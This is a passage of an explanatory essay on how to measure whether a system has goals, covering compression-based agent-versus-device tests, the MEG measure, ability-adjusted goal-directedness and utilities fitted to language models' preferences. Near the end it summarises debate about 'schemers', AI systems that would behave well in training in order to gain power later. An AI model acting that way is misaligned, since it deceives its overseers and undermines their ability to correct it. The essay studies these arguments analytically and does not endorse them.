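On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device mixture scores 64.49 nats. An agent mixture in which each agent keeps one goal throughout scores 92.14 nats, because the path is a very poor route to any single balloon. The gap of 27.7 nats gives odds of about a trillion to 1 that the triangle is a device.

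Orseau and colleagues then let the agent switch goals partway through, citing a 2009 observation by the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum that people often do so. With the path and the device mixture unchanged, the new agent mixture scores 30.30, and the odds that the triangle is an agent become about 700 trillion to 1.

The new mixture uses a "switching prior," a technique from data compression. At step t it assigns a probability of 1/(t + 1) to the agent dropping its current goal for another. With four goals, each switch adds about ln(t + 1) + ln 4 nats to the description, which is 4.4 nats at step 20. If the agent never switches, the description grows by at most ln(t + 1) nats. These additions are small, and allowing switches shortens the description of this path by 62 nats.

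A description that gives the agent a new goal at every step is longer than a list of its moves, because listing a move takes 1.39 nats and even an early switch takes more. Allowing the agent to change its goal at any time therefore doesn't let the description explain every path. Switching helps only when switches are rare, which is also when people find it natural to say that someone has changed their mind.

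The example still shows how much the result depends on which agents the observer considers. An observer who had not thought of switching would have been almost certain that the triangle was a device, and no further calculation within that model would have revealed the mistake. The observer could equally revise the set of devices. The devices in the maze have no information about their location, while the agents plan with a complete map. A device with one stored move for every cell would not shorten the description of a path that never returns to a cell, because each new entry takes 2 bits, the same as listing the move. If the triangle made the same trip every day, however, the stored moves would soon predict it very well. The observer could also add devices that switch from one table of stored moves to another.

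### Device programs that contain a planner

An observer could avoid these choices by including every device that a computer can simulate. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, provides a suitable prior, which gives each device a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of its program in some fixed general-purpose programming language. If the system follows a computable rule whose program is ℓ bits long, an observer using the weighted mixture of all these devices needs at most ℓ more bits to encode the system's behavior than one who knew the rule from the start.

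But some of these programs contain planners. Take a program that reads a utility function, works out the best actions and outputs them with the right error rate. Followed by any utility function u, it is a device program, and its length is ℓ(u) + c, where c is the length of the planner together with the model of the environment. If the agent mixture gives u a weight of 2^−ℓ(u), then every agent has a twin among the devices with 2^−c times its weight. It follows that

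P(record | device) ≥ 2^−c × P(record | agent), and so L(device) − L(agent) ≤ c.

Orseau and colleagues derive this bound from the invariance theorem, which limits how much the choice of programming language can matter. They say the universal prior already contains an "interpreter" for all agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the interpreter's length to the description. The argument assumes that a computer can do the planning, which is true for a maze but not for an ideal agent that considers every computable environment.

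Suppose the planner and the map take 4,000 bits. The agent description can then lead by at most 4,000 bits, however long the observer watches. This allows odds of up to 2^4,000 to 1, and the 10-bit lead from the straight path is far below the limit. But the average lead per step shrinks toward zero as the record grows. The limit also depends on the description language. If planning is a built-in instruction and the map is already in memory, c might be 5 bits, and the odds in favor of the agent description could never exceed 32 to 1.

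The compression criterion now depends on what "without it" means. If any device program counts as a description without the goal, attributing a goal saves at most c bits, where c is the length of a planner that the observer counts in the device's description but not in the agent's. If the observer counted the planner in both, the agent description would lose its guaranteed advantage. It is hard to believe that whether a robot has a goal depends on how the observer counts these bits.

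A defender could reply that a program made of a planner and a utility function does attribute a goal, so it counts as an agent description. This seems right, but it requires a way to tell which programs contain a goal. We can't tell from a program's length, and programmers can disguise a planner or spread its parts through other code. The criterion was supposed to replace the question of what is going on inside the system, but applying it requires answering the same question about the description.

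The agent description has a similar problem when it allows too many goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and beliefs. The proof, in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), constructs an imaginary environment. As long as the system does exactly what its policy prescribes, each step brings success with probability 3/4, but any deviation makes success impossible from then on. A system that believed it was in this environment and wanted to succeed at least once would have to follow the policy exactly.

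McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and say the Bayesian test has to overcome it. If any deterministic behavior is optimal for something, then being optimal for something doesn't distinguish one deterministic behavior from another. The theorem is less of a problem for a test based on description length, because the imaginary environment, like the bottle cap's trivial objective, takes about as long to describe as the policy itself. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining a real agent by a belief in such an environment would rarely if ever be fruitful, but they acknowledge that their framework has no way to rank attributions. One way to rank them is to count the bits each description takes.

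They also argue that a mechanistic description and a description in terms of goals and beliefs are two kinds of explanation of the same behavior, not competing hypotheses. This point is harder to answer. Bayes' rule with a prior of one half on each side treats the descriptions as alternatives of which exactly one is true, but the delivery robot with a planner is a mechanism that has a goal, so both descriptions are true of it. Orseau and colleagues partly agree, since they say that every physical system can be described in either way and that their posterior quantifies how much sense it makes, subjectively, to call the system an agent. On that understanding, "940 to 1" compares two descriptions and is not the probability of a fact about the triangle. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, drop the comparison and ask only whether a system's physical dynamics are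 consistent with its having beliefs and a goal.

### A prior that penalizes slow programs

Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening the bound on the agent's lead with a prior that penalizes slow programs. Planning usually takes a lot of computation, so such a prior gives less weight to a device with a planner inside it. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced a "speed prior" of this kind in 2002. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), Filan, Hutter and Leike describe a variant in which a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to produce the record has a weight of 2^−ℓ / t. Doubling the running time therefore lowers the weight as much as adding one bit to the program. This puts program length and computing effort, which differed in the example of Dennett's chess computer, on a single scale.

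The speed prior weakens the bound more when the planning is harder. If the computation doubles with every further step of the record, a device description that includes a planner is penalized one extra bit per step, and the agent description's advantage can grow without limit. In a small maze, a program can solve for the best moves once and look them up afterwards, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the record. The penalty then grows only logarithmically, and a record a thousand times longer adds about 10 bits. In a related result, Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor based on their prior makes only a logarithmic number of errors on a deterministic sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time.

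Orseau and colleagues point out that the speed prior may also penalize devices too heavily, so that everything looks like an agent. This could happen if every device can also be represented as an agent, because the agent model is penalized only for stating the utility function, not for planning.

Suppose a device program is 500 bits long and runs for about a billion (2^30) steps. Adding 30 bits for the running time brings its total to 530 bits. Now define a utility function that is 1 whenever the system does what this program would do and 0 otherwise. Stating this function takes the same 500 bits plus perhaps 10 more, and no bits are added for running time. The agent description is therefore 510 bits, 20 fewer than the device description, so it is favored by odds of about a million to 1 even though its "goal" is just a copy of the mechanism.

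To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose to "take away something from agents," for example by giving a utility function a weight of 2^−2ℓ(u) instead of 2^−ℓ(u). The copied mechanism then counts as 1,020 bits and loses to the device. This makes little difference to a simple goal, since one that takes 10 bits to state now counts as 20. But the penalty also applies to complicated goals that are not copies of anything. Suppose a system's goal takes 400 bits to state and the best device program for the same behavior takes 700. The goal is the shorter description, but with the doubled penalty it counts as 800 bits, so the comparison favors the device.

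The repair also depends on which speed prior the observer uses. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's original version is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a weight of 2^−2ℓ / t, which already counts the length of a device program twice. On that version, the device in the example comes to 1,030 bits and the copied mechanism to 1,020, so the copied mechanism is again favored. Xu and Rivera restate the model with a weight of 2^−λℓ(u) and leave the constant λ unspecified. Orseau and colleagues present the factor of two only as an example and do not argue that it is the right one.

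Someone could choose λ by trying values until stones come out as devices and people as agents. That would be a reasonable way to calibrate an instrument, but it relies on an independent idea of which things have goals, so the resulting bit counts could not be what makes something have a goal. The constitutive version of the criterion already needed something to single out one code. It would now also need a reason to prefer one exchange rate for computing time and one penalty on goals. Orseau and colleagues do not look for such reasons. They call their definition of agency relative and consider a prior tailored to the observer's background knowledge and computing power. The maze experiments used only the four goals and the simple reaction tables, so they do not test these universal priors.

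### A stone, a thermostat and a Go network

Orseau and colleagues also discuss three examples from Dennett, without calculating scores. One is a falling stone, which follows a parabola. Someone who said that the stone "wants to reach the ground" would still have to explain why it takes this curve and not another, while Newton's laws give the curve directly. The device description is therefore better, and few people would disagree.

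Even here, the outcome depends on which goals the observer considers. Physicists can also derive the parabola from the principle of least action, under which a thrown stone takes the path that minimizes a certain quantity, compared with all other paths between the same two points in the same time. A utility function that rewards low values of that quantity would predict the path exactly and might take about as many bits to state as Newton's laws. The comparison could therefore be close, but that would not persuade anyone that stones have goals.

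Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artifact that can support the intentional stance. Its device description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as simple as its agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting". If one is 3 bits shorter in some language, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the shorter one, and another language could reverse them. On the constitutive version, whether the thermostat has a goal would then depend on the choice of language. A defender could reply that the thermostat is a borderline case and that the criterion is right to treat it as one. That is a fair answer for thermostats, but it does not help with the mazes, where changing which agents were admitted moved the odds by a factor of more than 10^26.

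The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The complete program searched through possible continuations of the game, but the network, a trained function from board positions to moves, played at a high level without that search. Orseau and colleagues call the network entirely reactive, but still think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it, because a mechanical description would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. Like the delivery robot with a table of turns, the network might contain only stored responses that tend to win, with no representation of the goal.

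The comparison is also less one-sided than it looks. An observer has to know which moves are best to predict moves from the goal, and nobody can calculate perfect play on a full-sized Go board. In practice the observer would have to consult another strong Go program, whose length might then belong in the description. Even with perfect knowledge, many moves would be hard to predict, because several moves may preserve a win and a utility function that counts only the result treats them as equal. The network also makes its own kinds of mistakes, which a uniform error rate describes poorly. The weights predict every move exactly, so over a long enough record they would give the shorter description, as the program's text did for Dennett's chess computer.

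## Measuring how far a goal predicts behavior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how strongly a system pursues a goal by how much better a goal hypothesis predicts the system's choices than a uniform random guess does. Unlike the odds in the balloon maze, this measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), doesn't depend on how long anyone watches. The paper too starts from Dennett's intentional stance.

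### A mouse that usually goes to the cheese

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on and then moves left or right. The proposed utility function gives 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8.

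An observer testing the goal against this behavior has to know what a mouse with that goal would do, and the utility function alone does not determine this. Since real behavior includes mistakes, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success a mouse could have. For each level, they take the policy with the highest entropy, or average unpredictability, among those that reach it. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Any less random policy would contain some further regularity, such as a preference for left turns, that the goal does not imply.

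For a single decision, these policies have the form

π*(a | s) = exp(β U(s, a)) / Σ exp(β U(s, a′)),

where U(s, a) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The number β expresses how reliably the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. For a series of decisions, a similar formula also takes later rewards and later choices into account.

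Under this formula, worse mistakes are rarer. If three exits are worth 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The agents in the balloon maze treated all inferior actions alike, so if they chose the best exit equally often, they would take each of the other two about 17 percent of the time. Both patterns of errors are assumed rather than observed in real agents. A mouse that regularly misjudged one corner would fit the formula badly and get a lower score, even if it wanted cheese just as much as a mouse whose errors followed the formula.

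The full definition is

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | observations) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, D runs over its decisions, n_D is the number of options at decision D, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The observer picks π*, the maximum entropy policy that best predicts the system, and subtracts the score of a uniform guess from the score of π*.

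For the mouse, the best π* also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, while a uniform guess gets ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats, or about 0.28 bits, per decision. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

### When the goal pays for itself

MEG measures predictive fit and leaves out the bits needed to state the goal, so it stays the same however many bits that takes. If naming the goal takes 10 bits and each decision saves 0.28 bits, attributing the goal shortens the description only after about 36 decisions. For the perfect mouse, the descriptions with and without the goal are equally long at 10 decisions. If the observer also has to state the 80 percent, which takes 6.7 bits as in the robot's case, the 36 decisions become about 60.

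Choosing β to fit the record without a penalty also inflates the score when the record is short. MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating MEG from recorded behavior by replacing the expectation with an average, and they call the estimate unbiased. It is unbiased for any π* fixed in advance, but not if the observer chooses the best π* after seeing the record. A mouse that moves at random has a MEG of 0, but after a single move the best-fitting policy is either "always toward the cheese" or "always away from it", and the estimate is 0.69 nats.

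The larger difference is that MEG compares the goal only with a random guess, not with the best description that mentions no goal. The mouse faces only two situations, so a table of its usual moves takes 2 bits and predicts its behavior exactly as well as the goal does. If the goal takes 10 bits to state, the description that uses it stays longer than the one that uses the table, however many moves we observe, even though MEG is high.

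### What the measure guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues proved that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. An older method inserts the utility function into the formula with β = 1. With that method, doubling all the utilities changes the perfect mouse's average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse would seem keener on cheese just because the units had changed.

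They also proved that MEG is never negative and never exceeds the sum of log n_D over all decisions. A uniformly random policy scores 0, and a policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal one. The maximum is 6.9 nats for ten two-way choices and 69 nats for a hundred, so scores from problems of different sizes are not directly comparable.

MEG is zero for any utility function whose value the system's decisions cannot affect, because all policies then have the same expected utility and the most random of them is the uniform guess.

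An observer who doesn't know an agent's utility function can choose a variable and take the highest MEG that any utility function of that variable achieves. Suppose the delivery robot's turns affect its battery only through the corner where it ends the day. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem on what they call pseudo-terminal goals then implies that the robot's MEG is at least as high toward the corner as toward the battery. They see this as an advantage, because an agent directed at next week's events must also appear directed at tomorrow's, so an observer need not look far ahead to find evidence. But it also means that MEG can never be higher toward the battery than toward the corner, even if the robot's designers had the battery in mind.

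### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without stepping off a cliff along the top row, while wind pushes it one square toward the cliff with probability 0.3. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They calculated MEG for this reward function and for the best utility function that a small neural network could learn.

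In one experiment, the agent acted randomly on some steps and optimally on the rest. With 10 percent random steps, MEG was 2.4 nats for the true reward and 26.1 for the learned function. With 50 percent, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90 percent both were close to zero.

The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal region along the edge of the grid.

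| Length of goal region | MEG, true reward | MEG, learned function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the learned function stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the goal region, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behavior better than the reward for which it is optimal. In the first row, the learned function should score at least as high as the true reward if the network can represent that reward. It scores lower because the search can miss the best function, so MacDermott and colleagues present its score as a lower bound.

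The scores also depend heavily on the model of mistakes. An optimal agent scores 37.8 for the true reward, but one that acts at random in a tenth of its steps scores only 2.4. This is probably because random steps near a cliff lose a lot of reward, and the maximum entropy policy assigns low probability to mistakes that do so. To give these mistakes a higher probability, the observer has to lower β, which also weakens every other prediction. A learned utility function can avoid the problem by giving the cliff a smaller penalty.

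That freedom can make a utility function take more bits to describe than the behavior it is meant to explain. A function that assigns each of the 40 squares a separate value takes 120 bits even at a coarse 3 bits per square, while a table that names one of four moves for each square takes 80. "Reach the top right corner and avoid the cliff" is far shorter than either. A high score for a learned function is therefore weak support for a goal unless the function has a simple form.

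### Minimizers and self-imitators

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 nats for the utility function that rewards getting it, the same as a mouse that always gets it. This follows from the invariance result, which allows multiplication by −1. MacDermott and colleagues defend the equal scores by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be accidental, and consistent failure is also unlikely to be accidental. They add that anyone who prefers a signed measure can make the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random. The equal scores are harmless for compression, since one extra bit can record whether the mouse seeks or avoids the cheese.

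A more troubling problem is that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because a trivial objective like the bottle cap's predicts them perfectly. The theorem on pseudo-terminal goals makes this hard to avoid. A system's decisions are connected to later events only through its actions and observations, so its MEG toward those actions and observations is at least as high as toward any later event.

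MacDermott and colleagues leave the analyst to choose variables that exclude the system's actions, and mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative. The compression criterion already includes such a penalty.

### No cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, changed the mouse example to show where such measures fail. In one version there is no cheese, so all ways of moving are equally good and a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any mouse could. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it can't influence. That would follow if MEG compared the mouse's success with the best possible, but it compares predictions, and the score here is 0 by the result on causal influence. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the 0 but object that it is also the highest possible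 score, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed. This is true only in the sense that the goal doesn't help to predict any of them.

MEG has a real gap because it doesn't account for beliefs. A mouse might methodically search every corner for cheese that someone has taken away, but its MEG toward the cheese is 0 because the calculation uses only the actual consequences of its moves. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness, which fits the evidential version of the criterion. A defender of the constitutive version would have to include the mouse's beliefs in the description, as Dennett did, or accept that the mouse no longer has the goal once the cheese is gone.

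In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The score is again 0, because all policies have the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the result on causal influence covers this case, since one can model the mouse's choices as leading to different states with the same utility. The result assumes that no causal path leads from the decision to the utility, but its proof requires only this equality in expected utility. An imagined stone that wants cheese but cannot move also scores 0, because it has only one option and log 1 is 0.

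The example with two mice is harder to handle. If the mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on how the other chooses, and the causal diagrams behind MEG do not allow circular dependence. An analyst could hold the second mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the first mouse's surroundings, but the resulting score would apply only to contests against that opponent.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely an observer should specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and a tennis player might want to win or to win by a certain margin. MEG can distinguish these versions when they predict different behavior, as in CliffWorld, where the narrower goal fitted better. Versions that predict the same behavior get the same MEG score. Description length helps a little in that case, because an extra condition makes the description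 longer even if it doesn't improve prediction.

From these cases they conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. The first claim is too strong, because once an analyst has fixed the options, the variables and the utility function, MEG is a definite number that everyone can agree on. But they are right that the analyst has to make those choices, since the definition of MEG does not specify them.

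### Allowing for ability

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that a different measure might cure some of these problems. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a system uses its abilities for a given goal. They define

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the system's abilities − random performance).

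If a random tower of blocks averages 15 cm, a model builds one of 17 cm, and its abilities would allow 18 cm, then its GD is 2/3. A system that does worse than random gets a negative score, so the score now distinguishes minimizers from maximizers.

To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues broke tasks into parts. In one task, a language model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, with an error of about 10 percent. They first tested how well the model could estimate a single block's height, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well in the full task. All eight models took fewer measurements per block in the full task than in the single-block test. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built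 a poor tower without taking any. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from early 2025, came closest to using their full abilities.

This measure helps with a mouse that wants cheese but has a poor sense of smell. Its MEG is low, but its GD can be 1 if it does the best it can. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the same reason for caution about purely behavioral scores: consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal. MEG handles the stone and the black hole better, giving both a score of 0. GD is undefined for these cases, which Rajcic and Søgaard had hoped it would settle, because the best possible performance equals random performance and the formula divides zero by zero.

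GD also requires more than a record of behavior. Everitt and colleagues assume that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that made equally little effort on both would appear to lack the ability, and its score would be too high. Everitt and colleagues also test only goals the experimenter has stated, so the measure cannot discover a goal or show that attributing one shortens a description.

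### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that nobody had stated. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", showed them in pairs to 23 language models, and asked which outcome the model would prefer. The model had to reply with "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

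P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger gaps in utility thus make a choice more predictable.

The fitted utilities predicted comparisons left out of the fitting, more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Some of the utilities were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

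Later work has repeated the basic finding. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven newer models in four domains and predicted an average of 94.4 percent of held-out choices, ranging from 88.9 to 100 percent. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a follow-up on AI welfare by Ren and colleagues, who fitted utilities to interactions and reached 84.6 percent accuracy.

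Such accuracy amounts to real compression. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so listing the preferred outcome in each pair takes 124,750 bits, one per pair. A complete ranking of the outcomes takes about 3,800 bits. If the ranking is right for 85 percent of the pairs, identifying the exceptions takes about 76,000 more bits, which brings the total to about 80,000 bits.

The test comes close to the trivial case of a system directed at its own actions. Answering "A" does not get the model a kayak or reduce poverty, so its MEG toward those outcomes is 0, and the fitted utilities describe only which letters it writes. MacDermott and colleagues had warned that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would not be very insightful. The fitted utilities are nontrivial only because 500 scores account for so many pairs.

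### Rewording and circular choices

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities stay stable when the questions are presented differently. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabeled the options and placed the questions after long passages of unrelated code. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. Others doubt that such stability is general. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) studied surveys of language models' cultural values and argued that a narrow set of experiments can give an incomplete picture.

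Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a more demanding test, in which the rewording changes how good an outcome is. They took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of it, so the share of choices in the outcome's favor should never fall as the outcome improves. Averaged over 16 model configurations, this held for only 59.5 percent of the outcomes, although the models ordered the seven versions correctly 97 percent of the time when comparing them directly.

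The test is strict, because one small dip in six steps counts as a failure. If dips were independent, a dip rate of one step in twelve would produce this failure rate. A version's position in its series still helped predict held-out choices. The failures are therefore evidence against the claim that these models have coherent values, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a utility function compresses their answers.

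Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that the exceptions follow a pattern. They gave seven models four sets of 50 items to compare, including people whom a runaway car might hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Suppose a model had one utility per item, plus the same kind of noise for each. If it usually chose x over y and y over z, it would choose x over z at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

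This does not quite refute the model in *Utility Engineering*, which can also break the rule because it gives every outcome its own variance. An outcome with a slightly higher average than the others but enormous variance beats each of them only slightly more than half the time. But no choice of variances can produce a circle like the one with the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that in most cases a mixture of several orderings, with the model in effect drawing one for each answer, predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering. Each further ordering of 50 items adds about 214 bits to the description, so it has to save at least that many bits in encoding the answers. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ordering on three of the four tasks.

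### Predicting the same answers without a goal

Language models often favor an option because of its letter or position, which suggests a very short description that mentions no goal, such as "usually picks A". *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, treats the size of this bias as well established, though researchers dispute its direction. The bias alone predicts little. In *PerSo* (2026), where models chose between two persuaders shown in random order, 12 of 15 models picked the first option between 45 and 58 percent of the time. Knowing of a 58 percent bias saves about 0.02 bits per answer. Even the strongest bias in that test, 65.5 percent, saves only 0.07 bits, while a ranking that is right 85 percent of the time saves 0.39. In *Utility Engineering*, each pair of outcomes appears in both orders, so a rule about position cannot predict which outcome the model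 will prefer overall.

The order of the options matters mainly when the choice is close. When GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and they found that averaging over both orders improved the fit. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise found that position bias was concentrated where two options had nearly the same utility. But averaging removes some of the behavior before the fit is measured, so an exact description of the raw answers must include both the utilities and the position bias, which adds only a few bits.

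A more serious rival to the goal explanation is that the answers reflect a score that is not a utility. Chawla and colleagues used the same kind of model for the questions "Which city has the greater population?" and "Which isotope has the longer half-life?" A single score for each city can compress those answers very well, but this does not show that the language model wants cities to be large. Similarly, a language model choosing between outcomes could be described as scoring each one by how favorably its training text describes it and naming the higher one. This description mentions no goal, yet it predicts the same answers and is just as long as one that does. By the compression criterion, the forced choices alone therefore do not show that the language model has a goal.

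A utility should also predict what a system does to bring outcomes about. Mazeika and colleagues found that in larger models, the utility of a gamble was close to the average utility of its possible results. The largest models also named their highest-utility option in answer to more than 60 percent of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. These results are some evidence that utilities predict more widely, but they still come from answers about preferences rather than actions.

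Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the utilities affect the quality of a model's work. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the entry with the high-utility outcome 51.2 percent of the time (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). The models could adjust their effort, since judges preferred the entry 77 percent of the time when the prompt stressed the need to do well, and quality fell when winning would fund something harmful. The utilities may still have an effect too small for the judges to notice. But at 51.2 percent, knowing which outcome the model had ranked higher would save only about 3.5 bits in predicting the judges' choices over all 8,400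 comparisons, while stating a ranking of just ten outcomes takes 22 bits.

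## Does the criterion remove the gap between fitted and operative objectives?

The utilities that researchers fitted to language models' answers predicted further answers well, but they barely predicted the quality of the models' essays. One could conclude that the fit missed whatever goals the models really have. On the constitutive version of the compression criterion, this makes no sense, because a system has no real goal behind the pattern for a good fit to miss. If so, the distinction between fitted and operative objectives disappears. The argument has three premises:

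1. A system has a goal if and only if attributing the goal compresses the system's behavior.
2. The fitted objective is the attribution that compresses the behavior best.
3. There is no further fact about which goals the system has.

It follows that there is no separate objective for the fitted one to miss.

Premise 1 is not enough by itself, because someone could accept it on the grounds that objectives stored inside a system always leave compressible traces in its behavior. Premise 3 excludes that view. Premise 2 is partly a decision about how to fit. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and MEG leave out the bits needed to state the goal, so an analyst would have to add them. Premise 1 also allows a system to have several goals, so the premises make the fitted objective one of them. A defender who wants it to be the only one must add that only the best compression counts.

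Even then, the conclusion is only about goals. Someone who accepts the premises can still agree that the delivery robot's memory holds its charger's identification signal, and that replacing the signal would send the robot elsewhere. They only have to deny that this is a further fact about the robot's goals. An engineer who wants to know what replacing the signal would do still can't find out from the objective that best fits the robot's record.

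### Objectives as parts of a mechanism

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues started from the opposite view. They held that whether a system searches internally for options that serve an objective depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its inputs and outputs. On their account, a trained network's internal objective determines its behavior, and therefore which objective an observer will fit to that behavior.

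Their analogy is evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes. Plants carry out inherited routines, while human brains search for ways to get what people want. That search can lead people to do things evolution would not have favored, such as deciding not to have children.

Hubinger and colleagues assumed that internal search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they added in a footnote that it was unclear whether search was either necessary or sufficient for this. Critics later attacked the assumption.

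### Goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, came close to the three-premise argument while trying to refute a different one, about "schemers", AI systems that would behave well in training in order to gain power later. According to that argument, which the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had discussed in a report, training is more likely to produce a schemer because a great many goals could motivate scheming, while a system that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. Belrose and Pope reply that the same kind of counting would show that neural networks cannot generalize. Yet one network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, although almost all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers to most of the other 100 million or so problems.

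Belrose and Pope discuss goals in their essay because of a proposal by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would allow people to spread probability evenly over possibilities only at the level that explains the rest. If goals explain behavior, one could count goals even though one may not count behaviors, and the argument about schemers might survive. Belrose and Pope therefore reject "goal realism", the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental. They contrast it with "goal reductionism", the view that talk of goals only categorizes patterns of behavior. On the reductionist view, a network learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and people can choose whether to describe it as having a goal that "compactly explains its behavior". This view is roughly premise 3 and also slightly resembles premise 1.

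Under these definitions, a goal can help explain a system's behavior without being fundamental. A thermostat's setting, for example, helps explain when the heating comes on, although nobody thinks the setting is fundamental. An operative objective only has to help explain behavior, so showing that goals are not fundamental would not show that no system has an operative objective.

Belrose and Pope also argue that training is unlikely to produce a "goal slot", a separate component whose contents someone could swap while the rest of the system went on working. Drawing on the researcher Beren Millidge, they point out that this flexibility is inefficient, because the network has to keep information useful only for goals it doesn't currently have. This may well be true of many networks, but it is a claim about which mechanisms training tends to find, and it presupposes that having a slot differs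 from lacking one. The delivery robot with the stored signal does have a slot, so the argument can't show that slots never matter.

### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope next consider a system that does have an explicit inner objective. In an imaginary hospital, a language model proposes N plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past cases estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that this system's behavior may still not be well described as minimizing the odds of a lawsuit, because it depends on which plans the language model tends to propose as well as on how the classifier scores them.

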